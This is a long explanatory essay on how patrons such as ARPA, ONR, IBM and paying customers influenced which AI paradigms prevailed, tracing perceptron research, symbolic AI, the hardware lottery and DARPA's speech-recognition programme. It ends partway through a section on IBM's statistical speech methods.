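# How funders and customers shaped which AI paradigm became dominant

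## What an AI paradigm is and how those who pay can favour one

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that tries to make machines do things that take thought when people do them, such as playing chess, translating a letter or answering a question. The field took its name from a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, and its founders soon disagreed about how to proceed. Some wanted to write down the rules of reasoning and have a computer follow them. Others wanted to imitate the brain, or to let a machine learn by trial and error. Every approach needed computers, staff and years of work before it could earn anything, so each depended on patrons. A patron here is a state agency, company, investor, foundation or paying customer whose money or computing keeps a line of research going. Today one approach, the large neural network trained on text, dominates the field. Writers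 on its history disagree about how much of that outcome was due to patrons and how much to the technology itself.

A paradigm is a general approach to building AI, with its own methods, tools and measures of success. The term comes from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, and Dotan and Milli (2019), in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*, asked how well it fits this field. Much of it does, because researchers who commit to one type of model keep extending it to new problems, and when it fails they adjust it, or blame a shortage of data or computing, before they consider abandoning it. But Kuhn's paradigms usually rest on a theory that experiments can contradict, whereas no experiment can refute a type of AI model, because it is not a theory. Rival types of model can therefore compete only on performance, and someone has to decide which kinds of performance matter.

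### The rival paradigms

Symbolic AI consists of programs that reason by applying explicit, human-written rules to symbols. To make one play chess, a programmer writes down the legal moves and rules for judging a position, such as that a queen is worth about nine pawns and that an exposed king is bad. The program looks ahead by trying each move, each reply and each answer to that reply, then picks the move that leaves it best off if the opponent also plays well. Anyone can read the rules. But the number of possible sequences multiplies with every further move, which is why many symbolic programs worked on small puzzles and failed on large ones.

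A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units. It learns the strengths of the connections, called weights, from examples. For chess, the designer shows it many positions from past games, each with the move that a strong player chose. After each example, a procedure adjusts the weights slightly to bring the network's answer closer to the player's. Nobody programs in the value of a queen. Anything the network learns about queens is spread across the weights, where people have difficulty reading it. Other statistical methods also learn from examples but are not modelled on neurons, and "machine learning" covers both.

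Reinforcement learning (RL) means training a system by trial and error to earn a higher score, called the reward. The chess program plays against itself, gets a point for each win, and becomes more likely to repeat the choices that led to wins. It needs no record of human games. This approach descends from a checkers program that Arthur Samuel wrote at IBM in the 1950s. RL suits games because a game has a winner. It is much harder to apply to writing a letter of condolence, because there are no set rules for scoring one.

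A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text, then adapted to follow instructions and do tasks. In pretraining, the first and broadest stage, it is trained on very large amounts of text, including chess books and records of past games. Given the moves of a game so far, it continues the list. The same model can also identify the 1960 world champion or draft a lease, and this breadth makes it easy to sell.

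Robotics starts from a different problem. A robot has to find a chessboard with a camera, work out where the knight stands and grip it without knocking over the bishop. Text contains very little information about how to do this, so the data must come from moving machines or simulations of them, and both cost money.

These categories overlap. Today's language models are neural networks, and their developers refine them with RL. A robot may use all of the methods above. Funders and customers have influenced which approaches got serious money, when they got it, and which became supporting tools for others.

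### Four routes of influence

The simplest way to favour a paradigm is through direct grants. The Pentagon's research agency, ARPA (later DARPA), was the main American patron of early AI, and J. C. R. Licklider, who ran its computing programme from 1962 to 1964, believed in funding people rather than projects. According to *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024), ARPA gave MIT $2.2 million in 1963, much of it for Marvin Minsky's group, and then gave leading researchers at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon two to three million dollars a year with few conditions. Edward Feigenbaum, a student of the AI pioneer Herbert Simon, recalled an "in" group made up of the students of a few founders. Those founders mostly did symbolic AI, so an agency that funded people could favour that paradigm without comparing it with others.

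A patron can also favour a paradigm by deciding how results are scored, while leaving researchers free to use any method. Chess was an early test of machine intelligence, and according to *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), it drew researchers in the 1960s towards searching deep trees of moves because that improved play. DARPA later made the common task method a norm of the field. In this method, all entrants work on the same dataset and a neutral party compares their scores. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) credits this with fostering the move from symbolic AI to machine learning. Koch and Peterson point out that such tests rewarded accurate predictions, but not methods that people could understand or that were cheap to run.

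Even the size of the dataset can decide which model does better. Dotan and Milli sketch two imaginary models, one better when examples are few and the other better when they are plentiful. Whoever sets the number of examples therefore picks the winner, perhaps without noticing. Scored tests can also hold back the method that eventually wins. One researcher interviewed for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023) recalled that DARPA wanted to see metrics under Anthony Tether, its director from 2001. Some interviewees criticised the lack of money for ideas that scored badly at first, and thought it had held neural networks back until 2011. These are recollections, made after neural networks had won.

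Those who pay can also influence which hardware researchers use. A next-generation chip typically costs $30–80 million and takes two to three years to develop, according to *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020), so few research groups can commission one that suits their own ideas. The rest use hardware that someone else has paid for, and it may disappear if the funding ends. Thinking Machines, which made an unusual parallel computer in 1985, went bankrupt after its initial DARPA funding ran out.

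Customers are the most recent patrons to matter on a large scale. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, reports that revenue and investment have let Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading developers of language models, expand their computing faster than the world as a whole. Sales pay for the chips that train the next model. Customers want a working product and probably have no opinion about paradigms, but their purchases still support one. Revenue can also shape researchers' goals. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) describes a "goal lottery", in which incentives or luck lead a field to adopt goals that lack a good scientific or social case. Its example is OpenAI's definition of artificial general intelligence, which is based on outperforming people at most economically valuable work.

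### Lock-in and the nuclear reactor

Early support from a patron can have a lasting effect through lock-in, the state in which an early lead makes a technology hard to displace, even by a better one. The economist Brian Arthur used a small model to show how lock-in can arise, and Puffert sets out that model in numbers in *Path Dependence*.

Suppose that each of two technologies, A and B, gains a tenth of a point in value every time someone adopts it. Half the buyers have a preference for A worth two points, and the other half have an equal preference for B. Once A is more than twenty adoptions ahead, its lead is worth more than two points, so even the buyers who like B do better with A. From then on everyone buys A, which means that a patron who places the first couple of dozen orders for A has decided the market.

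Neither technology is better in that version, but in Arthur's other version buyers settle on the one that is worse in the long run. A is worth 10 points to its first user and gains one point with every ten adoptions, while B starts at only 4 but gains three points with every ten. The first buyer chooses A, and so does each later buyer, because B stays at 4 until someone adopts it. B would have matched A's value at thirty adoptions each. After ninety adoptions A is worth 19, whereas B would have been worth 31 if the same ninety people had chosen it.

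The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected that the owner of B could see the profit in this, sell it below cost to early buyers and recover the money later. Puffert replies that the cases people care about usually involve poor foresight, with neither buyers nor sellers having a table of payoffs to consult. Both points apply to patrons, who could fund B through its bad years but would have to believe in its eventual payoff of 31 before anyone had seen it.

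The standard example from a large industry is the nuclear reactor. Most of the world's power reactors are light-water reactors, which use ordinary water to cool the fuel and to slow the neutrons that keep the reaction going. Other designs use gas or heavy water. Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, traced the dominance of light water largely to its early adoption and heavy development, which began with the US Navy. The Navy wanted a compact engine for submarines, and light water suited that purpose. When the government then wanted a civilian power station, the naval reactor was the one American engineers knew how to build, and a plant of that type opened at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, in 1957. Every reactor built gave the manufacturers practice and made the next a safer purchase for an electricity company. In the 1960s General Electric and Westinghouse also sold plants at fixed prices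 and took losses on them. Liebowitz and Margolis describe the same tactic, but here the sellers used it for the technology that was already ahead.

Cowan treats light water as inferior to some of its rivals. The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International agrees that it was not an obvious choice and that gas-cooled reactors once looked likely to dominate, but it relies on Cowan for the explanation. An essay in the pro-nuclear Breakthrough Journal describes problems with the alternatives built in the 1960s and 1970s: sodium coolant leaked and caught fire, metals turned brittle, and the plants were expensive and often out of service. It adds that conventional plants were then cheap enough to leave little reason to work through such faults. Light water may therefore have been a worse technology that won through a head start, or a sound one whose rivals had serious defects. Its lock-in may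 not be permanent, since the United States is now building several reactors that do not use light water.

AI has its own sources of lock-in. A laboratory can abandon a model more easily than a utility can abandon a power station, but the chips, software and trained staff remain. Dotan and Milli note that as neural networks became popular, companies such as Google and Facebook wrote free software that made them easier to build, and chipmakers designed hardware for them. Researchers also came to compare models in conditions of plentiful data and computing, where neural networks do best. There is no real parallel to this change of standard with reactors, because a kilowatt-hour is the same whichever design produces it.

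### The hardware lottery

Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, coined the term "hardware lottery" for cases where an idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Her main example is neural networks. Most of the necessary mathematics existed by the end of the 1980s, but the field did not widely accept deep networks, which have many layers, until about two decades later. Training them requires multiplying large tables of numbers, which was slow on the ordinary processors of the time because they passed data back and forth through a single narrow channel. Deep networks became practical when researchers began using graphics chips that manufacturers had developed for video games.

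Before that, the available tools had favoured symbolic AI. Its researchers worked in LISP and Prolog, programming languages well suited to logical rules and awkward for neural networks, and Hooker doubts that the approach's long popularity can be separated from the convenience of these tools. She also describes capsule networks, a design meant to recognise objects from unfamiliar angles. They run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very poorly on the specialised chips that now do most AI work. Perhaps capsule networks would have failed on their merits, but the chips make it expensive to find out.

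Hooker concedes that her claim is hard to test, because we can't observe how AI research would have developed in the 1980s with different processors. Her account also makes it harder to explain a paradigm's success by what its patrons wanted. The people who paid for graphics chips mostly used them to play games, but they unintentionally did more for neural networks than many research agencies did.

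### The Bitter Lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, offers an explanation in which funders and customers play very little part. He argues that over seventy years the most successful methods were general ones that could use more and more computation. The cost of computing keeps falling, but it seems fixed over the few years of a single project, so researchers improve their programs by building in what they know about chess or speech. This helps at first, but progress levels off, and a cruder method using far more computing overtakes it. The computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. Search also succeeded in Go twenty years later, combined with learning from self-play. In speech recognition and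 computer vision, statistical methods and then neural networks replaced hand-built knowledge.

If Sutton is right, funders and customers can speed up or delay the success of the paradigm that will eventually win, but they cannot make a different one win. This view has considerable support. Symbolic programs broke down as problems grew, despite decades of generous funding. The best systems have also kept improving as developers use more computing power, although Hooker suspected in 2020 that larger networks were bringing diminishing returns.

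But cheaper computing does not by itself explain how much computing AI now uses. Before 2012, the amount behind leading results doubled about every two years, in line with the general progress of chips. After 2012, it doubled every 3.4 months, according to an OpenAI estimate that Dotan and Milli reproduce. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that the computing used to train leading language models grows fivefold a year, while the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year. Such growth requires funders willing to devote a rising share of the world's computing power to AI training. Funders also mattered in Sutton's chess example. Special-purpose hardware was usually a bad investment at the time, but Hooker lists chess among the few exceptions because the prestige of beating a human champion attracted corporate sponsors.

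Sutton's Bitter Lesson counts against hand-written knowledge. It gives no reason to prefer a network that learns from text to an agent that learns from games, since both can use as much computing as anyone will buy. Most contests since 2010 have been between two such methods, so even if the Bitter Lesson is entirely correct, funders or customers could still have decided the results.

### Three questions to ask of each case

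To judge how much a patron influenced the outcome, we need to know which rivals were available, why the patron treated them differently, and whether the winner would have won anyway. For the reactors, gas-cooled and heavy-water designs were available, and the Navy made its choice because it needed something to drive a submarine. Engineers still argue about whether the winning design would have won without the Navy.

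Knowing which paradigm won is not enough to answer the last two questions. If a patron backs neural networks and they win, the money may have decided the matter, or the patron may simply have picked the stronger approach. Later recollections are coloured by the result, because success makes old decisions look wise. The reasons a patron gave at the time are better evidence, because the patron did not yet know the result. A memo might justify the choice by a practical need ("we need this for submarines") or by technical merit ("this design outperformed the others in our trials"), and these reasons support different explanations.

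Stated reasons for funding still need careful reading, because officials write them for a particular reader. In the early 1970s, ARPA's researchers had to show that their work was relevant to the military. Feigenbaum told an interviewer in 1989 that they knew next to nothing about the military. The agency's staff found the researchers' attempts ridiculous, so they wrote the justifications themselves and attached them to the proposals that went to the agency's front office. The researchers never saw these justifications, which students found years later through Freedom of Information Act requests. A historian who read only the justifications would conclude that the Pentagon was buying weapons research, although Stanford's copies of the proposals show no military purpose.

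## The perceptron and the Pentagon's money, 1958–1971

Neural networks and symbolic AI were competing for Pentagon money by the early 1960s. The US Navy's Office of Naval Research (ONR) paid for the best-known neural network, the perceptron, which the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt designed at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, New York. ARPA, which had far more to spend, backed symbolic AI, and by 1970 most American researchers had given up on neural networks. In his doctoral thesis, *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991), the sociologist Mikel Olazaran found that this decline had begun years before Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT published *Perceptrons* (1969), the single book that short histories often blame for it. For the thesis, he interviewed researchers from both camps and two of the ONR officials involved.

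### How a perceptron learns

The Mark 1 perceptron, which Rosenblatt's team built at the end of the 1950s, filled a room. It took its input from a grid of 400 light sensors. Fixed connections, mostly laid out at random, ran from the sensors to 512 "association units". Adjustable connections ran from those to eight response units, which gave the answer. Small motors set the strength of these connections by turning variable resistors.

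A response unit multiplies each incoming signal by the weight of its connection and adds up the results. If the sum reaches a threshold, the unit outputs 1, and otherwise it outputs 0. With signals x₁ to xₙ, weights w₁ to wₙ and threshold T, the output is 1 when

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ ≥ T.

To train the machine, someone shows it a picture and compares its answer with the right one. If a unit outputs 0 when it should output 1, the learning rule adds a small fixed amount to the weight of every connection that was carrying a signal. If the unit outputs 1 when it should output 0, the rule subtracts that amount. If the answer is correct, the weights stay the same. In 1960 Rosenblatt published a theorem that if any setting of the weights can do the task, the rule will find one after a finite number of corrections. Minsky later said that he had not believed the theorem at first and admired Rosenblatt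 for guessing it. But the theorem does not guarantee that a suitable setting exists.

ONR had announced the project to the press in July 1958, before the Mark 1 existed, with a simulation on an IBM computer. The program correctly classified 97 of 100 squares as being on the left or the right. The New York Times reported that the Navy expected a machine able to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". Marshall Yovits, the ONR official responsible for the grant, told Olazaran that his agency welcomed the publicity because a government body needs public support. Rosenblatt complained about the coverage and was more careful in his scientific papers. He acknowledged there that the perceptron grouped pictures by how much they overlapped on the sensors, so it could not recognise a square in one corner as the same shape as a square in another.

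### Why one layer is not enough

Some tasks are impossible for a single layer of adjustable weights however long the training lasts. The simplest is exclusive-or, which means "one or the other but not both". Suppose a unit has two inputs, each either 0 or 1, and should output 1 only when exactly one of them is 1. Its weights and threshold would have to satisfy four inequalities:

- Inputs 0 and 0 must give 0, so 0 < T.
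- Inputs 1 and 0 must give 1, so w₁ ≥ T.
- Inputs 0 and 1 must give 1, so w₂ ≥ T.
- Inputs 1 and 1 must give 0, so w₁ + w₂ < T.

Adding w₁ ≥ T to w₂ ≥ T gives w₁ + w₂ ≥ 2T. Since T is positive, w₁ + w₂ must be greater than T. But the last line requires the sum to be less than T, so no such unit exists.

Adding a unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem. Each input has a weight of 1, and the output unit has a threshold of 0.5. The middle unit switches on only when both inputs are on, and it then sends −2 to the output unit. With one input on, the output unit receives 1 and fires. With both on, it receives 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 and does not fire. An association unit in the Mark 1 could have served as the middle unit if it happened to be connected to the right sensors. But those connections were fixed, so a perceptron could not learn the middle units it needed.

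Researchers understood the limits of single-layer networks early. J. K. Hawkins illustrated them with exclusive-or in a 1961 review, and noted that nobody had a general method for training the layers between input and output. To apply Rosenblatt's rule, a trainer must know what each unit should have done. The trainer knows this for the final output, but when that output is wrong, there is no obvious way to tell which of the middle units caused the error.

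Bernard Widrow, an engineer at Stanford University, partly solved the problem of training more than one layer. In 1960 he and his student Marcian Hoff found their own learning rule for a single unit, then built a machine in which several such units voted. When the majority was wrong, the machine adjusted whichever unit in that majority was closest to changing its vote. This worked because the second layer was a fixed majority vote, which made the effect of each change predictable. Widrow told Olazaran that when both layers could learn, his group "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded". Rosenblatt's 1962 book listed fifteen unsolved problems, including how to train earlier layers. He was most pessimistic about getting a perceptron to separate a figure from its background or to recognise relations such as one object being inside another.

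### What ONR and ARPA paid for

ONR backed both neural networks and symbolic AI. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), ONR and the Air Force paid for most of the work of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of symbolic AI, until the early 1960s. ONR also supported Minsky's early work at MIT, as the historian Thomas Haigh notes in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Communications of the ACM). ONR differed from ARPA more in the scale of its funding than in the paradigm it backed. It gave modest sums to individual scientists, while ARPA built up a few large centres.

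Licklider wrote in 1964 that AI was central to ARPA's mission because advanced command-and-control systems would depend on it. His broad idea of AI included pattern recognition, which was what perceptrons were for, so the National Research Council's account gives no reason to suspect a policy against neural networks. But ARPA chose people rather than projects, so its funding could favor other approaches without such a policy. Communications of the ACM reports that ARPA held no formal competitive review, and that Licklider, who had taught at MIT, later returned there to run Project MAC, the ARPA-funded computing project that included Minsky's group.

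Olazaran cites the sociologist James Fleck's estimate that ARPA supplied about 75 per cent of American AI funding in the ten years from 1964. The centres ARPA funded also had the best access to computers, which were too expensive for most other groups.

Marvin Denicoff, who was at ONR from the mid-1950s to the early 1980s, told Olazaran that ONR had $40,000–50,000 to offer at that time, whereas ARPA could provide hundreds of thousands of dollars or even millions. He said Rosenblatt never attracted money on ARPA's scale because "he wasn't offering a large pay-off", meaning a practical one.

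That explanation needs some caution, because Denicoff was speaking roughly two decades later and ARPA was not holding MIT to practical results either. Perceptrons also attracted military interest. *perceptron* (Dobson and Mosteirin, 2025), a book of poems and archival material about Rosenblatt, reproduces a drawing from a 1960 report by Albert Murray on using the machines for photointerpretation, the work of finding targets and other features in photographs. Perhaps Denicoff meant that Rosenblatt himself, who thought of the perceptron chiefly as a model of the brain, was not promising the Pentagon a usable product.

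Even the size of Rosenblatt's grants is uncertain. Richard O'Brien, who headed his division at Cornell University, told a memorial gathering in 1971 that Rosenblatt had received "hundreds of thousands of dollars a year" a few years earlier. O'Brien blamed the loss of that money on the Mansfield Amendment, a provision in the 1970 defense budget that limited the Pentagon to research with a direct military use. Denicoff insisted that Rosenblatt was failing to raise more money well before 1969. Both could be right. Rosenblatt also studied memory in rats and ways of detecting planets around other stars, and O'Brien may have been counting all his grants. Olazaran could not establish when the perceptron funding ended.

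Politics may also have played a part. Yovits recalled that Rosenblatt never received a security clearance because he had joined some kind of peace movement during the Korean War. ONR worked with him anyway, but other military sponsors may have been less willing to.

### From Minos to Shakey

At the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), a contract laboratory in California, the same people worked first on neural networks and then on symbolic AI. Rosenblatt visited around 1959, looking for engineers who could build something better than a motor to store each weight. Charles Rosen and Ted Brain, both trained as physicists, took up the idea with a small ONR grant, and in 1960 Rosen won a much larger US Army contract. Their machine, Minos, stored 6,600 adjustable weights in magnetic cores, more than any other neural network of the period.

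The Army's interest was practical, and the group tried Minos on military map symbols and aerial photographs of tanks. In one early test, it had to sort 75 slides of map symbols into 15 categories. After 75 passes through the slides, it was still making about five mistakes a pass on the same slides it was learning from. The test ended at that point because the projector broke.

By the mid-1960s the money was running out. Rosen told Olazaran that each small advance had become harder and no longer seemed worth the effort. His colleague Nils Nilsson thought the group had gone about as far as it could with neural networks. After three or four months of discussion, they decided to build a mobile robot. They hired Bertram Raphael, a former student of Minsky's, to help build it, and he taught them LISP, the main programming language of symbolic AI.

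Selling the robot to ARPA took another year and a half to two years. Rosen said that some of the people his group had to persuade "didn't like perceptrons", which the group was known for. This is the best evidence in Olazaran's interviews that people around ARPA had a view about the paradigm itself, as well as a preference for friends. It is still a recollection, but Rosen eventually got the money, so he had less reason for a grudge than Rosenblatt's supporters.

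The robot, called Shakey, used a television camera and a symbolic model of its surroundings to find its way among large blocks and could plan how to move a block from one room to another. The National Research Council quotes Nilsson, who described the centre's aim as "automatons capable of gathering, processing, and transmitting information in a hostile environment". Rosen remembered a Defense Department sponsor who hoped for a mechanical spy, an idea Rosen considered foolish, so at least one official seems to have believed in the project's military purpose more than the researcher did. At Stanford University, by contrast, ARPA's staff had to add military purposes to research proposals after the fact.

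Minos was already in trouble when the SRI group began planning the robot, so ARPA did not lure the group away from a promising line of work. The agency influenced what the group could do next, because a symbolic robot could get funded and no patron was offering comparable sums for another neural network.

Widrow's group left the field at about the same time, but he does not mention ARPA in his account of why. He had failed to train a second layer, so he applied his single-unit rule where it worked, in antennas that could tune out interference. Others used the rule in modems and to cancel echoes on telephone lines.

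### What Minsky and Papert proved

When *Perceptrons* appeared in 1969, Rosenblatt's group was the only one of the three main American groups still working on neural networks. Minsky and Papert had argued publicly against his machine for years, so their arguments had influence before the book was published. The book dealt mainly with perceptrons that had one layer of adjustable weights and association units that each received input from only part of the picture. Without such a limit, one association unit could take input from the entire picture and compute the answer by itself, and there would be little to prove.

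Minsky and Papert proved that a perceptron can tell whether the number of lit points in a picture is odd or even only if at least one association unit is connected to every point in the grid, however large the grid is. This problem is called parity, and with two points it is exclusive-or. A perceptron that needs such a unit loses its main attraction, which was reaching a judgement by combining many simple local observations.

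They also applied the exclusive-or argument to whether a perceptron could determine if a figure is all in one piece. Suppose a long figure is in two pieces, and no association unit receives input from both ends. Changing either end joins the pieces, but changing both leaves two pieces again. For the perceptron to answer correctly after either change alone, each change must raise the sum above the threshold. Making both changes raises the sum even further, so the perceptron wrongly reports one piece.

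These theorems are correct, but their importance was open to dispute. Minsky and Papert pointed out that an ordinary computer program could do both tasks with very little memory, which made perceptrons look worse than symbolic methods. David Block, a mathematician who had worked with Rosenblatt, replied in a 1970 review that people cannot do these tasks at a glance either. Nobody can see whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots. Block thought such failures hardly mattered if the aim was to imitate human perception. That is a reasonable defence of perceptrons as a model of the brain, but it would not have reassured Army officers who wanted a machine that could find tanks.

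Minsky and Papert did not prove similar limits for networks with several trained layers. They offered an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile" and called it an important research problem to confirm or reject this. Many readers took the judgement as part of the proof. The successful training of deeper networks decades later showed that it was wrong, but in 1969 it matched the experience of everyone who had tried to train such networks.

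Papert (1988), in *One AI or Many?*, wrote that *Perceptrons* had demonstrated much less than people believed. He also admitted to "some hostility" behind the book, and said that part of the motive was to stop funding and effort from going into misleading attempts at practical applications. Papert therefore objected to the applications that perceptron researchers were pursuing, while Denicoff remembered Rosenblatt failing because he lacked applications. Papert was writing after neural networks had revived, when he had good reason to play down the book's verdict, but his admission about funding is more credible because it did not help his reputation.

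### Whether the money decided the outcome

Olazaran argues that institutions closed the debate. He points out that the mathematics did not require researchers to abandon multilayer networks, and that Block said so at the time. But by then symbolic AI had ARPA's money, the computers and the leading university centres, while Rosenblatt was isolated and lacked the support to reply effectively. SRI's neural network group did not get a computer for simulations until June 1964, when its project was nearly over.

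Olazaran is persuasive on how a theorem about one kind of machine became a judgement on a whole paradigm, but less so on why the researchers left. He starts from the principle that technical superiority results from settling a controversy and so cannot be what settles it, which rules out a technical explanation before he has looked at any evidence. Yet his own interviews support a technical explanation. Rosenblatt, Widrow and the SRI group all tried and failed to train more than one layer, and two of the three had moved on about three years before *Perceptrons* came out. Neither of those two described being persuaded to give up a method that was working.

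Hardware was an obstacle too, because manufacturers could not yet put very large numbers of components on a chip. Yovits thought that a larger machine "would have been pointless", and he was not sure what Rosenblatt would have done with more money. He had been Rosenblatt's patron, so he had no obvious reason to belittle the work. But a patron could also have funded the search for a better training method, which required mathematicians more than machinery. Researchers were closer to such a method than they knew. Back-propagation, which was used to train several layers in the 1980s, generalised the rule Widrow and Hoff had found in 1960.

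In 1965 a funder could choose between symbolic programs and single-layer networks, since networks with several trained layers were still only a hope. It is harder to establish why ARPA preferred the symbolic programs. Licklider argued at the time that AI would be useful for command and control, but his argument was for AI in general and would have covered perceptrons too. The reasons for favoring one paradigm over the other, such as the lack of a pay-off from perceptrons and the dislike of them that Rosen encountered, come from interviews in 1989.

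Symbolic AI would probably have led through the 1970s whoever was paying. Single-layer networks cannot compute some functions, and neither an equal share of ARPA's money nor a much bigger perceptron would have changed that. But the money could have kept more people working on the training problem. Rosenblatt was still building a new perceptron, meant to see, hear and speak, when he died in a boating accident in July 1971. Only a few scattered researchers carried on through the following decade, so ARPA's choice may have delayed the return of neural networks by some years.

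## Speech recognition and DARPA's scored tests, 1971–1995

In the 1960s ARPA favoured symbolic AI by funding people it trusted, but it influenced speech recognition (turning spoken words into text) through targets and tests. The agency set a numerical goal in 1971. From the mid-1980s, by then renamed DARPA, it ran regular tests in which every group's system had to transcribe the same recordings. Researchers could use any method, and by the end of the 1990s they had largely settled on one statistical method over programs built on hand-written rules of language.

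### John Pierce's attacks

John Pierce, a vice president at AT&T's Bell Labs, did much to make American officials wary of research on language. In 1964 he became chairman of ALPAC, a seven-member government committee on machine translation. In its 1966 report, the committee was very sceptical of the field's progress, and the government then sharply cut funding for the field. The committee wanted some research to continue, including work on practical ways to evaluate translations, and said that money should go "hardheadedly toward important, realistic, and relatively short-range goals".

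Pierce was much ruder in "Whither Speech Recognition?", which he wrote alone in 1969. He thought a machine could not take general dictation unless it knew English about as well as a native speaker. He compared most researchers in the field to "mad inventors or untrustworthy engineers". He called their work "an experience, not an experiment", because they built elaborate systems and learned nothing definite from them.

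The complaint behind the insults was reasonable, because a funder had no good way to tell a sound system from an impressive demonstration. Older researchers interviewed for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* remembered that people then judged a language program by whether it did something no machine had done before.

### ARPA's five-year target

Lawrence Roberts, who ran ARPA's computing office, started the Speech Understanding Research programme in 1971 against the advice of a National Academy of Sciences committee. According to the National Research Council, he wanted a system that could handle 10,000 words spoken by anyone. His advisers, who included Newell and Licklider, recommended limiting it to 1,000 words on a restricted subject, spoken in a quiet room. Roberts committed $3 million a year for five years and intended to pay for five more.

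Reddy's *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding* sets out the goals. A system had to accept connected speech, without pauses between words, from many speakers. It could use about 300 million computer instructions for each second of speech. Its semantic error rate had to be below 10 per cent, so mishearing a word did not count as an error if the system still got the meaning of the sentence right.

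Raj Reddy's group at Carnegie Mellon University built the two systems that did best. One of them, Hearsay-II, applied symbolic AI to sound. *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*, by Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, describes a set of separate programs, each with knowledge of one level of language, such as syllables, words or grammar. The programs wrote their guesses on a shared "blackboard", where other programs could build on them or lower their ratings. Suppose one word could be "till" or "tell", and a later word "rings" or "brings". The system then has four possible phrases, from "till Bob rings" to "tell Bob brings", and the programs for grammar and meaning help it choose.

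Harpy's designers compiled the vocabulary, pronunciations and grammar in advance into one large network, in which every path was an allowed way of saying an allowed sentence. To recognise a sentence, the program looked for the path that best matched the sound, keeping only the best path and a few close rivals at each step. This made it fast, but it could not recognise a sentence that was missing from the network.

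The table gives results for these two systems, two earlier Carnegie Mellon systems, and HWIM, which the contractor Bolt, Beranek and Newman built.

| System | Year | Test | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearsay-I | 1972 | Several tasks | 45% of words, 69% of sentences |
| Dragon | 1974 | Several tasks | 51% of sentences |
| Harpy | 1976 | 1,011 words, document retrieval | 3% of words, 5% of meanings |
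| Hearsay-II | 1976 | Same vocabulary as Harpy | 16% of meanings with Harpy's grammar, 26% with a more complex one |
| HWIM | 1976 | Over 1,000 words, travel planning | About half of meanings |

Harpy comfortably met the target. Erman and colleagues later reported that Hearsay-II interpreted 90 per cent of its test sentences correctly, which would put it at about the limit. The table is not a fair ranking, because the systems were not all tested on the same task and HWIM's grammar allowed more words at each point in a sentence.

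### Why the money stopped

DARPA never paid for the programme's second five years. The National Research Council traces this to the tests. Nobody had settled the details of scoring when the programme began, so people argued about the results, and some DARPA managers decided that the programme had missed its goals. Reddy, however, described it as one of the few cases in which a five-year prediction in AI came true on time and within budget.

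Two officials of the period remembered George Heilmeier, who took over DARPA in January 1975, as hostile to AI. Telepolis' *Creating the Needed Interface* collects their recollections and states that the speech project had met its milestones. Licklider, who had returned to run the computing office, was sorry to see the project end. He at first thought Heilmeier was "dead against AI", but later wondered whether he had misjudged him. Denicoff, the ONR official who explained why Rosenblatt's grants stayed small, remembered that Heilmeier doubted the whole of AI, tried to get rid of it and settled for cancelling the speech programme as his "one pound of flesh". Both men had supported AI research and were unlikely to blame the researchers, but Harpy's 5 per cent error rate, against a limit of 10, fits their account better than it fits a plain technical failure. Because the scoring was in dispute,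 a sceptical director could dismiss even a good result.

The linguist Mark Liberman dates the gap in American funding for speech recognition and machine translation from 1975 to 1986, and attributes it to Pierce. Pierce can't be the whole explanation, since ARPA began a $15 million speech programme two years after his 1969 attack. Liberman's starting date is also slightly early. Lea's *Contributions of Speech Science to the Technology of Man-Machine Voice Interactions* dates the ARPA project from 1971 to 1976, and the project's contractors were still demonstrating systems in the autumn of 1976. Some later accounts say the project lasted six years, perhaps because 1971 to 1976 covers six calendar years, but it was planned and budgeted for five.

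### IBM's statistical method

IBM set up its own speech group in early 1972 for a commercial reason. Frederick Jelinek (2009) recalled in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT* that the company feared its customers would one day have all the computing power they needed, and that somebody suggested speech recognition would use a great deal of it. Jelinek, an engineer on leave from Cornell University, took charge of the group later that year. IBM's researchers attended ARPA's meetings but did not compete in its programme.

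Jelinek and his colleague Lalit Bahl had both written their theses on information theory, the mathematics of sending messages over noisy channels. They treated speech in the same way, as a string of words that reaches the listener in distorted form. The recogniser's job is to find the words that are most probable given the sound. Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability, states that

P(words | sound) = P(sound | words) × P(words) / P(sound).

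The recogniser is comparing different guesses about a single recording, so P(sound) is the same for all of them and can be ignored. It therefore chooses the words that maximise

P(sound | words) × P(words).

Suppose a recording could be "the ship sailed at noon" or "the sheep sailed at noon". The sound fits "sheep" slightly better, with a probability of 0.003 against 0.002 for "ship". But people talk about ships sailing far more often, so the ship sentence might have a probability of one in a million and the sheep sentence one in a hundred million. Multiplying the two probabilities for each sentence makes "ship" about 67 times as likely, without any rule about sheep.

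The group used hidden Markov models to estimate P(sound | words). Such a model treats a word as a chain of states, which roughly correspond to the stages of saying it. At each moment the model either stays in the same state, as when a speaker draws out a vowel, or moves to the next. It produces sounds along the way, some more probable than others. Researchers estimate the probabilities of these moves and sounds from recordings. The states are "hidden" because the recogniser has only the sound and must infer them.

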